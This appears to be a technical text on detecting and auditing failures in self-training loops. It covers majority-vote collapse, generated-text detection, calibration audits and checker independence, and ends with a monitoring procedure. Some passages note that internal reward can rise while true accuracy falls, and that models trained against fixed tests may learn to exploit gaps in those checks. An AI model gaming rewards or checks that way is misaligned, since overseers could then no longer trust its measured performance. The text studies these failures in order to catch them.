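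The variety of a model's answers becomes a poor warning signal once engineers optimise for it. Under long majority-vote training, a model may give the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to parameters that move all answers in the same direction, because the votes on every problem push those parameters at once. In a small model, a bonus for using the possible answers equally often stabilised the spread of answers, but the model then collapsed in a different way and accuracy still suffered. Ding also tried to predict collapse from the untrained network. The predictions ranked runs by risk but were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

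To tell whether a rising reward is a warning sign, someone has to compare it with checked accuracy. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over successive rounds while scores on external tests collapsed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends tracking entropy, the spread of rewards, the distance from the original model and the size of the gradient for signs that a run is about to fail. It reports that problems usually show up in these measures 30 to 100 steps before they show up in the reward. Under a majority-vote reward, though, the reward may keep rising as accuracy drops, so an engineer who waits for it to fall before acting could end up with a useless model.

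The guide's advice to set thresholds before a run has some support. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) set a rule using four collapsed runs and then left it unchanged. The rule flagged all three collapses in a held-out set, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a rule that catches only 37% of collapses would catch all three one time in twenty.

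An engineer can test how a model responds to repeated reports without knowing the true answer, because the engineer knows how far the model's belief should move. A clearly labelled copy should leave the log-odds unchanged, and an independent report should move them by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Both tests are needed because a model that ignores every report would pass the first.

Engineers should measure the share of inputs derived from the system's own outputs after filtering, because a filter can raise that share. For example, if 300 of 1,000 documents derive from the system, and a filter keeps 90% of these and 30% of the rest, then 270 system-derived documents and 210 others remain. The share rises from 30% to 56%. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that systems also record the evidence behind each action.

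### Detecting generated text

Without provenance records, engineers can look for statistical traces of generated text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, use three: how varied the vocabulary is, how steeply the frequency of phrases drops from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Generated text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The detector puts the three values in a list $f$ and calculates its distance from ordinary human text,

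$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ holds the average values for human text and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. If the three were uncorrelated, a text that was 2, 2 and 1 standard deviations from the averages would score 3.

When the researchers used no scoring models from the generator's family, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.96. Each test had only 12 human and 12 generated documents, and the researchers ran it twice. They did not compare the detector with standard ones or test it on text from repeated generations of training. On hand-written repetitive text, vocabulary alone tracked the degree of contamination slightly better than the combined score.

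Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not measure the feedback loop. It would flag an accurate article written by an unrelated model, but miss an article written by a journalist who got the wrong date for the bridge from the system.

### Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the number of training steps a model takes to collapse. Engineers train the model with majority-vote rewards and count the steps until its "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key.

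Across seven models, those that lasted longer without collapsing also gained more from separate training on correct answers. Measuring how long a model lasted used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training, so it could help engineers choose which model to train. However, three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the difference between these two groups may account for much of the correlation.

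Reward accuracy, the share of solutions that receive the correct reward, falls far too late to serve as an alarm. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are wrong and five of them agree. The majority vote wrongly rewards those five but correctly gives the other three nothing, so reward accuracy is 37.5% even though the model got nothing right. It drops below 1% only when nearly all the solutions agree on wrong answers.

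The formula that He and colleagues give for reward accuracy compares each vote-based reward with one from the answer key, although they also say that the measure needs no correct answers. At 32 problems per step, the longest run would need answers for up to 6,240 problems.

### An audit of fifty cases

Suppose a system states 95% confidence in every answer but is right 85% of the time. An auditor draws 50 answers at random and finds out which are right. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

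$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{50}}\approx0.05,$$

so the gap of 0.10 is about two standard errors.

A calibrated system would average 2.5 errors in 50 answers, and this one averages 7.5. If the auditor raises an alarm at six or more errors, she catches this system 78% of the time and wrongly flags a calibrated one 4% of the time.

Smaller gaps take more cases to detect. The auditor needs about $4a(1-a)/g^2$ cases for a gap $g$ to equal two standard errors at accuracy $a$. The trivia loop ended with 56.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.049, which would take about 410 cases.

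Mistakes in the answer key can look like overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. The models were 86% and 88% accurate by the official answers. After the researchers inspected every answer marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, the figures were 91% and 92%. If a system stated 95% confidence, corrections of this size would remove about half of the apparent gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The researchers don't report inspecting the answers marked right, so their corrections could only raise accuracy.

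### Sampling what the system rejected

An audit sample has to come from everything the system handled, including what it rejected. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 records, keeps 800 and deletes 200. If 720 of the kept records are right, an audit of only those would show 90% accuracy. But if 120 of the deleted records were also right, the filter has removed a seventh of all the correct records, and these may be the ones that contradict the system. An auditor can detect this by sampling 50 records from each group. To estimate accuracy for all 1,000, she weights the two groups' accuracy rates by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 84%.

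Reviewers who check only doubtful answers would have missed the fall in accuracy among the most confident fifth of the trivia loop's answers. In some systems, rejecting a case also prevents the outcome that would show whether the decision was right. For example, a rejected loan applicant never gets a loan to repay. Auditors of these systems have to choose cases before the system decides, and approve some of them even if the system would reject them.

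### Reusing the audit set

An audit set stops being an outside check when engineers repeatedly tune the system on it. Suppose they try 20 versions, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, and keep the one that scores best on the same 50 cases. On average, the winner scores about 94%. If the system reports 95% confidence, that confidence now looks almost justified, though the winner's true accuracy is still 85%. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. It still closes the feedback loop again, because the engineers are selecting versions that happen to do well on those 50 cases.

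Myakala and colleagues showed a related mistake in their detector. They first set its alarm threshold using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate was 21% on new documents in three of six subject areas. Setting the threshold on 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six areas. Most of these documents came from templates, so the exact rates may not apply to real text.

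### How independent the checker is

Checking 50 answers by hand takes time, so engineers may use a second model to do it. If that model learned from the same sources, it may share the first one's errors. For example, if 85 of every 100 answers are correct, the second model might approve all 85, plus 9 of the 15 wrong ones because it makes the same mistakes. The audit would then report 94% accuracy, and a system with 95% confidence would appear well calibrated.

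Repeated samples from one model can also share the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question from two models. All three repeated the original mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A second model can also find errors that don't exist. In the same study, one model checked another's biographical claims against Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts.

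| Check | What it establishes | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | Whether another model accepts the answer | Errors the two models share |
| Measured outcome | What happened after a decision | Cases with no outcome, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Program tests | Whether the code works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether that statement expresses the intended claim |

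Program tests and proof checkers stay reliable as the model improves, which is a strong reason to prefer them where they apply, but they can still check too little. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but gets 2100 wrong. A proof checker will accept a theorem about all numbers that are both even and odd, even though no such numbers exist. Training against a fixed check may also teach a model to exploit such gaps. Neither method can establish when a bridge was built, which someone has to look up in the archive.

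### A monitoring procedure

Repair takes less training when it starts early. In one of the runs on children's stories, Zhang gave models from different generations the same brief training with 0.5% real data. Afterwards, the generation 4 model had a perplexity of 57 and the generation 8 model had 124. Longer training with 10% real data brought both down to between 36 and 39.

A workable order for engineers is as follows:

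1. Before the loop starts, save the original model and data, and begin recording which inputs descend from the system's outputs.
2. Collect cases that the loop will never train on, including ones it would reject, and obtain the answers from an outside check. Use one part for tuning. Seal the rest and use each batch for a single audit.
3. Measure accuracy, confidence and entropy, calibrate the model on the tuning cases, and write down the alarm thresholds.
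4. After every round, check entropy, the variety of answers, the response to repeated reports and the share of inputs that descend from the system. If any of them crosses its threshold, pause training and audit at once.
5. Audit at fixed intervals even when there has been no alarm. Give the new version and the last approved version the same 200 sealed questions, and check the most confident answers separately.
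6. If accuracy has held but confidence has risen above it, recalibrate on the tuning cases. Entropy matching to the calibrated starting model is an alternative here, because the audit has shown that accuracy stayed the same.
7. Stop training if the new version is less accurate by more than two standard errors, even if its reward and confidence are still rising. For example, if 16 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the net loss is 12 and its standard error is about $\sqrt{16+4}=4.5$. Chance alone would cross this limit in about one audit in 44, so a second sealed batch can test the result while training stays paused. If the loss is confirmed, return to the last approved version and do not restart the same loop without adding outside information.
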